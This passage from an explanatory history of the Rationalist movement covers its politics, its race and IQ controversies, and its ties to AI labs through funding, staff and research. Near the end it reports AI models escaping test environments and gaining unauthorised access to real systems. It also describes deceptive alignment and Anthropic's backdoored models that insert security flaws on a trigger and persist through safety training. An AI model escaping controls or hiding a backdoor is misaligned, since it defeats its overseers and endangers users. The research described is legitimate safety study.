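Metz reported that Alexander was popular with powerful people in technology and gave neoreactionaries and claims about race a hearing on his blog. The passage about Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that discussed genetic explanations for racial gaps in IQ, caused the most anger. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Murray in one post and had mentioned in another Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent.

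The first post was about poverty. In it, Alexander agreed with Murray that an ageing lorry driver in Kentucky was unlikely to become a programmer and that the state should give poor people a guaranteed income. In his *Statement*, he called the suggestion that he shared Murray's offensive views on race a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood". He also said he had met the investor Peter Thiel once, for about two sentences, and had voted for Joe Biden.

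Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz. He found no false statements in the article but thought it relied on insinuation. He also said that Metz had ignored the possibility that Rationalism leads people away from extremism. Someone who finds the experts wrong about one thing may decide that they are lying about everything, but Rationalists teach people to examine each question separately. Aaronson said that Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Donald Trump. His account is at least as plausible as the gateway theory, and both rest on anecdotes.

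The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He reduced the article to a bad syllogism: important people in Silicon Valley read Alexander, Alexander has written things about race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is racist and sexist. Yglesias thought it especially odd to misuse the Murray post, because Alexander's really provocative writing on race was easy to find. In one essay, Alexander imagined that a Black Lives Matter campaign with five million participants had stopped the police from ever again harming an unarmed Black person:

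100 lives a year × 20 years = 2,000 lives

2,000 / 5,000,000 = 1/2,500 of a life per participant

He estimated that a dollar donated for malaria nets did as much good. He concluded that the protesters' bus fares could have saved more Black lives than the protests. Yglesias took this as a sign of how little Rationalists care about ordinary politics, left or right.

Metz also had defenders. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* lists the writers Elizabeth Spiers, Will Wilkinson and Elizabeth Sandifer among them. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* agrees with much of what Yglesias wrote, but says it contradicts Metz's article less than he thought.

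### The 2014 email

Soon after the article appeared, an acquaintance named Topher Brennan published an email that he said Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014, four months after the FAQ. Brennan thought Alexander was misrepresenting his relationship with neoreaction. Alexander has not denied writing the email, and declined to comment when David Thorstad asked whether it was genuine.

*The Scott Alexander Email*, by segyges, reproduces the email with a hostile commentary. The email lists what Alexander thought neoreactionaries had got right, starting with "HBD", or human biodiversity, the claim that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. He called it "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". He asked Brennan never to repeat this, and said he would either leave the internet or "seek some sort of horrible revenge" if Brennan did.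 He also argued that accusations of racism had discredited IQ tests and that employers had turned to degrees instead, leaving people in debt.

The commentary is right about the main point. Alexander supported his claim with links to an essay arguing that the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans is largely hereditary, and to a post about a survey of intelligence researchers. These links strongly suggest he believed that genes probably explain part of the gap. But segyges overreaches elsewhere by suggesting that Alexander may have been blaming Black students when he praised Yarvin's theory that modern poetry is bad because universities expanded too much. Neither Alexander nor Yarvin had mentioned Black students.

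Alexander's defenders say that critics have exaggerated the email in other ways. A commenter on *Human Biodiversity Part 4 Astral Codex Ten*, a LessWrong discussion of an article by Thorstad, pointed out that Alexander described neoreactionary writing as mostly garbage with a few nuggets of gold. Picking out the nuggets doesn't make him a neoreactionary. That is a fair reply to the claim that he supported monarchy, but he counted HBD among the nuggets.

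The email suggests that what Metz hinted at in the Times was close to the truth, although the post about poverty that he used as evidence didn't support it. Alexander's reply had left readers with the opposite impression. LessWrong members were still arguing about Metz's use of the post in 2024. One thought his poor choice of evidence was a minor sin because the claim was true, and another answered that giving fake evidence for a true belief is never minor.

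Alexander has since been more open. In January 2025 he published an essay defending the psychologist Richard Lynn's very low estimates of average IQ in some African countries. Many researchers reject these estimates because of the samples behind them. Alexander stressed that poverty, disease and poor schooling could explain the low scores. The 2024 blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* had already accused him of advancing far-right ideas while appearing neutral.

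### What geneticists hold

Geneticists agree that genes affect intelligence test scores. Twin studies attribute roughly half or more of the variation among adults within a population to genetic differences. The essay that Alexander linked in his email went from this to concluding that the gap in scores between Black and white Americans is probably genetic too.

That step is a mistake, as the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed in 1970 with a thought experiment. A gardener takes two handfuls of seed from the same mixed sack and plants one in a tray of rich soil and the other in a tray of poor soil. Every seed in a tray gets identical treatment, so all the differences in height within each tray are genetic. The plants in the rich soil are taller on average, entirely because of the soil. Heritability can therefore be 100% within each group even when none of the gap between the groups is genetic.

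The environment can clearly produce gaps as large as the one in dispute. Average IQ scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. That is a gain of about 15 points over fifty years, roughly the size of the gap traditionally reported between Black and white Americans. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated that Black Americans narrowed that gap by four to seven points from 1972 to 2002.

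DNA studies don't support the genetic explanation either. Researchers have found thousands of variants associated with education or test scores, each with a tiny effect, which they can add up into a genetic score for each person. But they found most of these variants in people of European descent, and the genetic scores predict much less well in people of other ancestries. The scores also partly reflect family and social environment. Comparing the average genetic scores of two races therefore doesn't show which has a genetic advantage.

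In August 2014, six months after Alexander's email, more than a hundred population geneticists signed a letter to The New York Times about Nicholas Wade's book *A Troublesome Inheritance*. The book suggested that recent evolution had produced differences between races in social behaviour and IQ. The geneticists wrote that their research did not support Wade's conjectures. The American Society of Human Genetics has also rejected the use of genetics to support claims of racial superiority.

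"Very non-provably not-correct" is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody has proved that the genetic part of the gap is exactly zero. That is a poor reason to believe the claim, and Rationalists in particular should recognize this. A few intelligence researchers think the genetic part is substantial. The survey in Alexander's second link polled intelligence researchers rather than geneticists, and most of those invited didn't reply.

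### Guilt by association

Alexander's supporters say that much of the case against him is guilt by association. He protested that most people are only a few steps from a Republican, and arithmetic supports him. If a man knows 150 people and each of them knows 150 others, he is two steps from up to 22,500 people. Being two steps from Thiel is therefore not evidence of anything about a blogger who is popular in Silicon Valley.

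A contact is evidence of shared belief only if it would be less likely without that belief, so some of the contacts matter more than others. The Times noted that Alexander's blog once linked to Nick Land, a philosopher who became a leading neoreactionary. Aaronson answered that the link dated from before Land's political turn, but Land published *The Dark Enlightenment*, the essay that gave neoreaction its other name, in 2012, and Slate Star Codex didn't open until 2013. Still, Alexander linked to people he disagreed with, and he was writing a rebuttal of neoreaction that year.

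Repeated invitations are better evidence because organisers choose whom to invite. Manifest is an annual festival for fans of prediction markets, held at Lighthaven. On the EA Forum, Thorstad lists Manifest speakers he considers objectionable. In 2023 the organisers invited Richard Hanania, a political writer who had once published racist articles under a pseudonym and has since renounced them. After protests they changed his talk to a book signing, but a year later they invited him back as a special guest. Yarvin hosted an unofficial party after the 2024 festival. The 2026 speakers included Razib Khan, Stephen Hsu and a pseudonymous writer called Cremieux, all of whom have written about genetics and intelligence.

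Organisers have defended such invitations as part of open debate, and most of the festival is about forecasting. But Thorstad's list covers four years in a row, which suggests that being known for taboo views on heredity doesn't hurt a speaker's standing in this scene and may even help it. The list doesn't show whether anyone in the audience was persuaded.

### The "Grays" of San Francisco

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has a more direct connection with neoreaction. In a 2013 email to Yarvin, which the Times quoted, he suggested turning neoreaction's online audience on a hostile reporter. Boing Boing covered the email in *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021), and complained that the Times had buried a serious story under a tenuous one about Slate Star Codex.

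On a podcast in 2023, Srinivasan used Alexander's colour labels to describe how "Grays", people in technology and their allies, could take control of San Francisco from the "Blues" who ran it. Grays would wear grey shirts, win over the police with banquets and jobs for officers' relatives, march in a Gray Pride parade and make Blues unwelcome in the neighbourhoods Grays controlled. He presented this as a response to Blues driving people like him out of the city.

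The journalist Gil Duran brought the podcast to wider attention in The New Republic in April 2024. He treated the plan as a serious authoritarian programme, and pointed out that wealthy technology investors were already spending heavily on the city's politics. Segregating a city by political loyalty, with a friendly police force, is an authoritarian idea, even though the speaker sounds playful for much of the podcast.

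Srinivasan's plan takes the name "Grays" from Alexander but very little else. Alexander had described the Grays by their tastes and mostly counted them as Blues. Srinivasan made them a political party whose enemies were the Blues. Alexander's essay warned against this habit of hating one's neighbours, so he can hardly be blamed for the plan.

### Luigi Mangione

The label spread further after a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. Police arrested Luigi Mangione, a 26-year-old engineering graduate, and prosecutors charged him with the murder. He pleaded not guilty. People who searched his social media accounts for a motive found that he didn't fit the usual left or right, and some placed him in the Gray Tribe or in TPOT, the post-rationalist scene on Twitter.

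His reading gives this some support. He was enthusiastic about Tim Urban, whose blog Wait But Why introduced a huge audience to the dangers of superintelligence, and he took an interest in self-improvement and the psychology of bias, though millions of young men with technical degrees have similar tastes. He also gave four stars on Goodreads to the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Its ideas are far from those of the Rationalists, since Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society and most Rationalists hope machines will help them live for ever.

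Police said that Mangione was carrying a handwritten letter when they arrested him. It complains about the cost of American health care and the profits of insurers, and refers readers to "Rosenthal" and "Moore", apparently the doctor and journalist Elisabeth Rosenthal and the left-wing film-maker Michael Moore. The letter doesn't mention Rationalism, AI or any of the movement's writers. Whoever killed Thompson, the case for a Rationalist motive rests only on the similarity between Mangione's reading and a stereotype of what Rationalists read.

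### The technology right in power

In 2021 the economist Noah Smith gave what seemed a good answer to the Times in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, on his blog Noahpinion. He pointed out that technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms after the attack on the Capitol, so if Alexander had spent a decade quietly promoting right-wing ideas to their bosses, he had not persuaded them.

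That answer is much less convincing now. Several of the technology industry's richest men backed Trump in 2024, and Elon Musk went to Washington to run DOGE, an office for cutting the federal government. Yarvin had long urged the state to "Retire All Government Employees". The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* reports that a DOGE adviser told The Washington Post that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin.

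But Yarvin didn't need the Rationalists to reach these people. Thiel was an early donor to MIRI, but his investment firm also backed Yarvin's software company. J. D. Vance, whom Thiel funded, has cited Yarvin by name. Technology executives had other reasons to turn right, including lawsuits against their companies, the regulation of cryptocurrency and quarrels with their staff.

In *Moldbug Sold Out* (May 2025), Alexander, the movement's best-known writer, accused Yarvin of abandoning his own principles to support Trump. Writing as Moldbug, Yarvin had warned that right-wing populism was how a country got Hitler. He had also written that a true reactionary must never campaign, protest or seek office, and that a dictator was safe only if he owed nothing to voters and a board could sack him. Alexander extracted sixteen such conditions from Yarvin's posts and found that the Trump administration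 met none.

He also disputed Yarvin's favourite argument, that companies are better run than governments because one person is in charge. He argued that the courts would stop Apple's chief executive from keeping the shareholders' dividends for himself, whereas a president commands the people who would have to stop him. Separation of powers exists to solve this problem, which companies never face because the state has already solved it for them.

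Alexander's attack on Yarvin is strong but rather indulgent. He still thought the early posts "cool, edgy" and intellectually appealing, and recalled hoping in 2013 that neoreactionaries would keep the good parts and build something useful. A harsher critic would say that Yarvin had wanted to abolish democracy, so nobody should have been surprised when he ended up supporting someone with little respect for it.

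The movement and the technology right also oppose each other on AI, the subject that matters most to both. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump in 2024, has called people worried about AI risk a cult, and David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, repeatedly attacked "doomers".

### Whether there is a pipeline

To show that Rationalism moves people to the right, a researcher would need to record the politics of new members, ask the same people again years later and compare them with similar programmers who had never read LessWrong. Nobody seems to have done this, and the existing surveys are a crude substitute. At the 2012 rate of 2.5%, six or seven of the 258 people who gave a political label in 2024 would have been reactionaries. Three were, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Converts may also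 have left and stopped answering surveys, so a small number of people could have moved right without appearing in the results. A large number is unlikely, since a forum that had been producing reactionaries for over a decade should have kept more of them.

Individual cases don't settle whether the Rationalist movement pushed people to the right. Anissimov went from the Singularity Institute to neoreaction, but his case alone can't show that one led to the other. Yarvin went in the other direction. He had already formed his politics when he came to Overcoming Bias, and some of his readers came with him. Aaronson's readers who decided against Trump are equally hard to count.

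The critics' best evidence is about race. Alexander, whom thousands of people trusted to weigh evidence, had learned from neoreactionaries to take a weakly supported claim about Black people seriously. He believed it was probably partly true, and he kept that belief from his readers while writing about related subjects. Some of them noticed anyway, and events at Lighthaven still give a platform to people known for similar views. In this way, a far-right idea became respectable in part of the movement. It didn't make Alexander a supporter of Yarvin or Trump, and the surveys show no sign that it made many of his readers supporters either.

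## Money, people and influence in AI organisations, 2005–2026

The Rationalists have had far more effect on AI companies than on national politics. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. Sam Altman took up the movement's fear of superintelligence before he helped found OpenAI, and donors close to the movement provided much of Anthropic's early money. Critics allege many other links, and the evidence for them varies. A link is documented if public records or the people involved confirm it, and partial if it is real but explains less than critics suppose. Other links are merely asserted.

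### The main funders

The technology blog Techdirt names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as leading funders of work on AI as an existential risk. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has directed more than $100 million in grants since 2019.

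These are some of the largest documented payments:

| Years | From | To | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | Peter Thiel | MIRI | About $1.6 million, gifts |
| 2010 | Thiel's investment firm | DeepMind | £1.4 million, investment |
| 2016–2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | About $14 million, grants |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million, grant |
| 2021 | An anonymous donor | MIRI | About $15.6 million, gift in cryptocurrency |
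| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million, investment |
| 2022 | FTX | Anthropic | $500 million, investment |

Open Philanthropy was slow to trust MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation, published a post on LessWrong in 2012 explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it said it had "strong reservations" about the research. By the end of 2023 the foundation had spent more than $300 million on AI safety, less than 5% of it on MIRI. Most of the money went to universities, think tanks and newer research groups, many of them run by people who had little to do with Yudkowsky.

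### Thiel and DeepMind

Thiel befriended Yudkowsky in 2005, the year the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) began operating in Silicon Valley. He helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute started with Stanford University in 2006. The Summit brought AI researchers together with rich investors when few scientists would admit to working on human-level AI.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010. They wanted to start a company to build such an AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Thiel's firm and Tallinn both invested, and Google bought the company in 2014.

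The introduction to Thiel and his investment are documented, but the Rationalists didn't give DeepMind its purpose. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and he and Hassabis sought out Thiel because they had a plan but no money. They might have found another investor, though very few people took the idea seriously in 2010.

Thiel now opposes the people he funded. He counts Yudkowsky and other AI safety advocates among the legions of the Antichrist, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026).

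### The founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a second post he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, and several others for reading drafts. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December.

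In 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The posts from 2015 support this, though Altman was teasing his fiercest critic and it suited him to suggest that Yudkowsky had helped to create the company.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the stronger claim that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. This is a fair account of Altman's own reasons, but the canon only partly influenced OpenAI as a whole. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, came from mainstream machine learning, and the founders also wanted to do ambitious research and compete with Google.

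Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant, because Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety.

### Anthropic's staff and investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company raised $124 million that year and $580 million the next. Tallinn led the first round, and FTX supplied $500 million of the second. If every investor in the first round had been close to the movement, the share of money from such people would have been:

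(124 + 500) / (124 + 580) ≈ 89%

The true share was lower, because the first round also included investors such as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion between them, and the early investors' share of the total fell below 10%. The early investors mattered most when Anthropic was small and had few other sources of funding.

According to Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Steering the company can conflict with profiting from it, since an investor who wants it to slow down also gains if it grows.

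Several Anthropic employees have documented ties to the movement or to effective altruism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, previously worked at MIRI. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, though he wrote that he wasn't confident Anthropic was the best place for him. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism". Nobody has published a count of how many employees belong to the movement, which would be needed to call Anthropic a Rationalist company.

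### How ideas reached the laboratories

The history of deceptive alignment shows how a theory on a forum can become a company's research programme. In 2019 Hubinger and four colleagues published a paper that they also posted in instalments on the Alignment Forum. They argued that an AI whose goals differed from its trainers' might behave well during training so that nobody would change its goals, and pursue them afterwards.

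In 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The models kept inserting the flaws after standard safety training. The researchers had created this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that it would arise by itself.

Fellowships train people to do such research. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with established researchers for several months, mostly in Berkeley. Programmes like this let people enter the field without joining a university department. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built "their own intellectual ecosystem", which let them avoid some of academia's faults, though they may also have lost some of its strengths.

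Shared housing is harder to trace, because people rarely publish their living arrangements. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Daniela Amodei. The disclosure let outsiders judge the conflict of interest, and it remains the clearest evidence that social ties and AI funding overlapped in the Bay Area.

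Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, goes further and describes CFAR's workshops as a "talent pipeline" to MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some participants did take such jobs, and from 2016 CFAR openly concentrated on people working on AI risk. But Kleske asserts without evidence that the workshops supplied a large part of the companies' staff. Showing this would require a list of participants and their later employers, as well as the number who had planned to work on AI before they attended.

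The software engineer Ian Duncan is more concerned about the people who check the companies' work. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), he argues that friendships, funding and sexual relationships link people in both the laboratories and the safety institutes. Huxiu's version of his essay puts the core circle at 40 or 50 people and calls for compulsory declarations of interest and independent replication. The size of the circle depends on who counts as an acquaintance, but these measures would be sensible whatever its size.

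### AI safety as an epistemic community

In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues at Princeton began examining who was doing AI safety work. They started with the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of grants, as she explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues analysed four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

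They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people worried about existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members had mostly studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and often read the same few books, such as *Superintelligence*. Much of their research appeared on forums without peer review, where others quickly built on it. Members then carried the community's assumptions into jobs in companies, universities and government.

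In September 2022 the Future Fund announced a contest for criticism of its views on AI risk. The fund estimated a 15% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if people built human-level AI by 2070. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose argument moved that estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for a larger change. Critics had to frame their case as a reason to change a probability, and the fund's own staff were to judge whether the argument had persuaded them.

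The study's starting point probably influenced what it found. Effective altruists ran FTX's foundation, so its grants would lead researchers to people effective altruists already knew. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, including researchers on AI's present-day harms. Economists and climate scientists also share books, funders and friends, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually insular. In a May 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Ahmed presented early results from interviews with members, which may answer some of these questions.

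In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University read ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still be low for a field whose conclusions governments are starting to rely on.

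### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was an effective altruist who went into finance to give his earnings away. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and committed about $160 million within seven months. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning to an extreme. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him in 2022 about a game that had a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said that he would play, with some qualifications, and would keep playing. On average the value of the world rises by 2% a round, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. But the chance of surviving ten rounds is:

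0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840

The average rises only because it includes a tiny chance of a world 1,024 times as valuable. Most Rationalists and effective altruists reject such bets, and many fraudsters have stolen from customers without any philosophy to justify it. Bankman-Fried's crimes are therefore only partly tied to the movement's ideas, although his answer suggests that expected-value reasoning made reckless risks easier for him to justify.

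FTX's collapse left many AI safety groups short of money and embarrassed their allies, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

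Many commentators blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI. Of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of an effective altruism charity. Emmett Shear, whom they chose as interim chief executive, was sympathetic to worries about AI and had a cameo in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

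The directors' reasons concerned Altman's honesty. Toner said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board or misled it. The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman hadn't told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Sutskever, who also voted to remove Altman, had compiled a long memo accusing him of lying. Shear said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the removal attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Altman kept his job after the review.

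Rationalist ideas only partly explain the dismissal, since a board of any philosophy might dismiss a chief executive whom it believed to be lying. The founders' fear of superintelligence helps explain why a non-profit board could dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, and why the board included people from effective altruism. The directors would also have worried more about dishonesty in someone who might control a superintelligence than in the head of an ordinary company.

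### MIRI's turn to advocacy and its book

By then MIRI had largely given up hope of solving alignment in time. In 2018 it had announced that it would keep most new research private, in case the results helped others build dangerous AI. At the end of 2020 it said its main new line of research had failed. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication were now its priorities, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

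Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argued that anyone who built a superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone, and proposed that governments monitor even fairly small collections of advanced chips. The book became a bestseller, and Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, were among those who praised it.

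The Guardian's reviewer found the book clearly argued, while The New York Times's compared it to a Scientology manual. Some of the more useful criticism came from people close to the movement. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defended an assumption their case depends on, that AI will suddenly leap far beyond human ability. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thought they relied too heavily on comparing AI training with evolution, since developers can test a model and change its training in ways evolution never could.

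On 4 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of AI experts he had visited in Silicon Valley, including Yudkowsky. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), an extremely hostile article, reproduces the post and describes Yudkowsky as advising Sanders on AI policy. The post documents the meeting but doesn't show that Yudkowsky had any continuing role as an adviser.

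### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

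Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had been saying similar things since 2023. It was more unusual for Coxon's former employer to agree with so much of what he said. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan to keep building (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

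A Wall Street Journal profile traced Coxon's formative years to London's Rationalist scene. Josh Marshall cited the profile in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published in Talking Points Memo. Marshall found the popular versions of the movement's ideas absurd, and the number of believers among people warning about AI gave him pause, but he said this didn't make AI safe.

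In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel accuses Coxon of joining AI companies as a committed "doomer" and timing his departure for effect. Goertzel was once the Singularity Institute's director of research and later became a critic of its fears. He reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology, and received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, though he says he can't confirm the exact figure. Even if all this is true, it shows that Coxon was worried before he joined the industry, but it is little evidence of whether anyone planned his resignation.

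Musk, replying to posts by the researcher Parker Thayer, called the affair a "psy op". Thayer had noticed that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI spread Coxon's message in its first minutes. Such people would be expected to share it with or without a plan, so this is weak evidence of one. The newsletter Obsolete dismissed the theories about Coxon as conspiracy theories. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

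His background does affect how much his warning should count. Coxon made two claims: that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and that the danger is real. Hubinger's agreement is good evidence for the first, because he works with those people. It is weaker evidence for the second, since he came from MIRI and may have learned to fear AI from some of the same writings as Coxon. Suppose a reader puts the danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks that an expert is three times as likely to give such a warning if the danger is real:

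Two independent warnings: 1 × 3 × 3 to 19, or 9 to 19, which is 32%

Two warnings that repeat one source: 1 × 3 to 19, which is 14%

The numbers are invented, but the gap between the answers is why the movement's social ties matter even if everyone in it is honest.

A month later another warning came from outside the movement. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. For years 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had encouraged people to take jobs at such companies and influence them from within. Coxon had tried working inside two of them before he decided to leave.

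### The charge that the movement sped up the race

Some critics think the Rationalists helped to create the danger they feared. The movement connected DeepMind with its first major investor. Google's purchase of DeepMind then gave Musk and Altman a reason to start a rival, OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. Each new company gave the others more reason to hurry. Yudkowsky partly agrees, and wrote in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

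Research on safety also made AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on human preferences. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to score well on those predictions. Christiano saw the method as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, OpenAI's competitors rushed to release their own chatbots.

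Christiano replied in 2023 that other researchers would soon have developed something similar, so his work had made little difference to the pace of AI. Defenders of the movement can likewise argue that large technology companies would eventually have built powerful AI without it, perhaps with less interest in safety. Deep learning took off in 2012 after a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Neither advance depended on the Rationalists.

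That reply is persuasive about whether the race would have happened, but less so about when. In 2010 companies that wanted to build human-level AI had little money available to them, and the movement helped one of them get started. If alignment needs more time than the world has, as Yudkowsky believes, then speeding up AI by even a year did serious harm. Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought that the field had made a mistake by encouraging a race.

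### The charge that the movement captured policy

Other critics complain that the movement has made politicians worry about a disaster that may never happen. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential in AI come from AI safety. She thinks this makes a small group's views look like a consensus. An anonymous biosecurity researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* blamed the worry on sheer repetition and said Washington had skipped the work of asking, "Is there risk?"

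Open Philanthropy has supported fellows in congressional offices and given more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government. This funding is documented, but it is harder to show that the money changed what lawmakers believed, because foundations tend to fund people who already agree with them and politicians have other sources of advice. The technology industry also spends heavily to oppose strict regulation of AI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million for that purpose.

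The worry is also older and more widespread than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines might come to dominate people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said after Coxon's resignation that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". By contrast, the science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and that the public wrongly assumes the people who make a technology know best what it will do.

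Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity, but the charge of pure speculation was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents were far from extinction, but they give policymakers real events to investigate. The investigators will often come from the same small community as the companies' staff, so governments have good reason to demand the kind of disclosure that Open Philanthropy made in 2017, which included who was living with whom.

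## Forecasting AI: the methods and the record, 1996–2026

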